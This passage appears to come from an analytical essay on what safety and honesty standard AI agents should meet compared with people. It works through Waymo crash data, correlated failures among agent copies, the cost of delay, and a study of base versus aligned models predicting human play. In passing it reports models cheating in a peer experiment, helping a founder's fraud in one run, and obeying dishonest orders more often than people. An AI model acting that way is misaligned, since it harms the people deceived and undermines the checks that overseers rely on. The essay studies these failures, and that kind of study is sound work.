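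Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its cars with people driving in the same areas. By September 2025 the cars had covered 127 million miles, and the company reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Deaths are too rare for that distance to settle much about them separately. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe:

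ln(20) ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

Average human driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash five times as often as attentive drivers. If attentive drivers have 1 crash per million miles, the average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

An automated car that is 20% safer than average has 1.12 crashes, so it is still 12% more dangerous than an attentive driver.

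Scanlon and colleagues (2022), who worked at Waymo, made this comparison with computer reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either a simulated driver who was always sober and watching the road, or Waymo's software. The simulated driver avoided 10 of the crashes and the software avoided 12. The software therefore avoided 12 more crashes than the real drivers, who avoided none, but only two more than the attentive simulated driver, a difference that could easily be luck in a sample of 16.

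Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard describes how people should drive and is stricter than average human driving. The equivalent for an office agent would be the conduct of a careful and honest employee. Researchers could estimate this conduct by testing people whom colleagues or employers trust, but they would have to select these people before seeing their test results.

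### Many copies with one fault

Even a careful employee's rate of misconduct may be too lenient a standard for an agent, because many copies of the agent can share one fault. Suppose 1,000 accountants each have a 1% chance of falsifying a report this year, independently of one another. About 10 will do so, and almost certainly no more than 30. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one agent do the work instead, with a 1% chance that something in this year's forms causes them all to falsify their reports. The expected number is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

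If every false report does the same amount of harm, the expected harm is also the same, and the argument gives no reason for a stricter standard. It does give a reason if 1,000 false reports at once do far more than 1,000 times the harm of a single report, for example by setting off a financial panic.

Shared faults also weaken checks. If two people each have an independent 5% chance of approving a fraudulent payment, both will approve it 0.25% of the time. Two copies of an agent with the same error rate that always fail together will both approve it 5% of the time, or 20 times as often. An agent that matches one worker's error rate can therefore make an office much less safe if its copies check each other's work.

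Copies of a real model fall somewhere between these extremes. In the peer experiment described at the start, one model cheated in every case and another never did, which suggests that copies can behave very much alike. But in the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder in one run and refused to send his misleading notice in another. Developers can also correct a fault in every copy at once, which no employer can do with people. The fairest comparison is between an office of people and an office of agents, each with its usual checks.

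Köbis and colleagues also warn that total dishonesty could rise even if an agent is no more dishonest than a person, because people will delegate more work once delegation is cheap and easy. This is a good reason to limit what agents do, but it doesn't show that each agent should meet a stricter standard.

### The cost of a stricter standard

Requiring an agent to behave better than people can lead to more misconduct if people do the work until the agent meets that standard. Suppose people cheat in 5% of cases and an agent in 3%, and the developer holds the agent back until its rate falls to 1%. For every 10,000 cases people handle during the delay, they will cheat in 200 more than the agent would have.

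In driving, the cost is in lives. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars drove a quarter of the miles with 20% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about

40,000 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2,000 lives

a year, so waiting five years for a better car would cost about 10,000. This assumes that the cars would replace average driving, and that early crashes wouldn't turn the public against them and delay adoption even further.

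The argument is weaker when an agent does work that nobody would otherwise do. If an agent sends a million sales messages a day that no person would have sent, every lie in them is an additional one. I would be much less willing to accept a human rate of dishonesty from such an agent.

### When training for approval reduces likeness

Training an agent to give answers that people approve of can make it a worse model of what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair contained a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version from the same developer, trained further, typically on examples and human preferences.

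Shapira and colleagues showed each model the rules of a game and the play so far, then read off the probability it gave to each possible human decision, rather than having it play the game itself. They correlated these probabilities with 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. In each comparison, the model with the higher correlation won. They also tested one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

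| Task | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the result for repeated games, since base models still won about five times as often when both models in a pair received identical prompts. The history of play seems to matter more. In comparisons on the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that aligned models predict what people approve of, which works until players start to retaliate or build reputations.

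They explain this with a formula for a common kind of preference training. In theory, the trained model's probability of a choice is proportional to

base probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where the reward measures how much human raters like the choice, and β controls how closely the trained model has to stay to the base model. Suppose a base model plays the public goods game exactly as people do, giving 0, 10 and 20 tokens with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Raters give these choices rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and β is 0.5. After training, the probabilities are about 1%, 90% and 9%. That is almost exactly how the invented agent plays.

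The 120 pairs provide strong evidence for these open models, but the published p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ overstates its strength because it treats the 235 comparisons for repeated games as independent, when 97 of them come from the Qwen family. The pattern doesn't depend on Qwen, though, since base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families. The study tested how well models predict people, and a model that predicts retaliation well might not retaliate when it plays.

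Alignment also trains models for many things besides good behaviour, such as following instructions, so it can make a model less like people without making it more ethical. The LLMs that Köbis and colleagues tested had all received such training, and they carried out more of the dishonest orders than people did.
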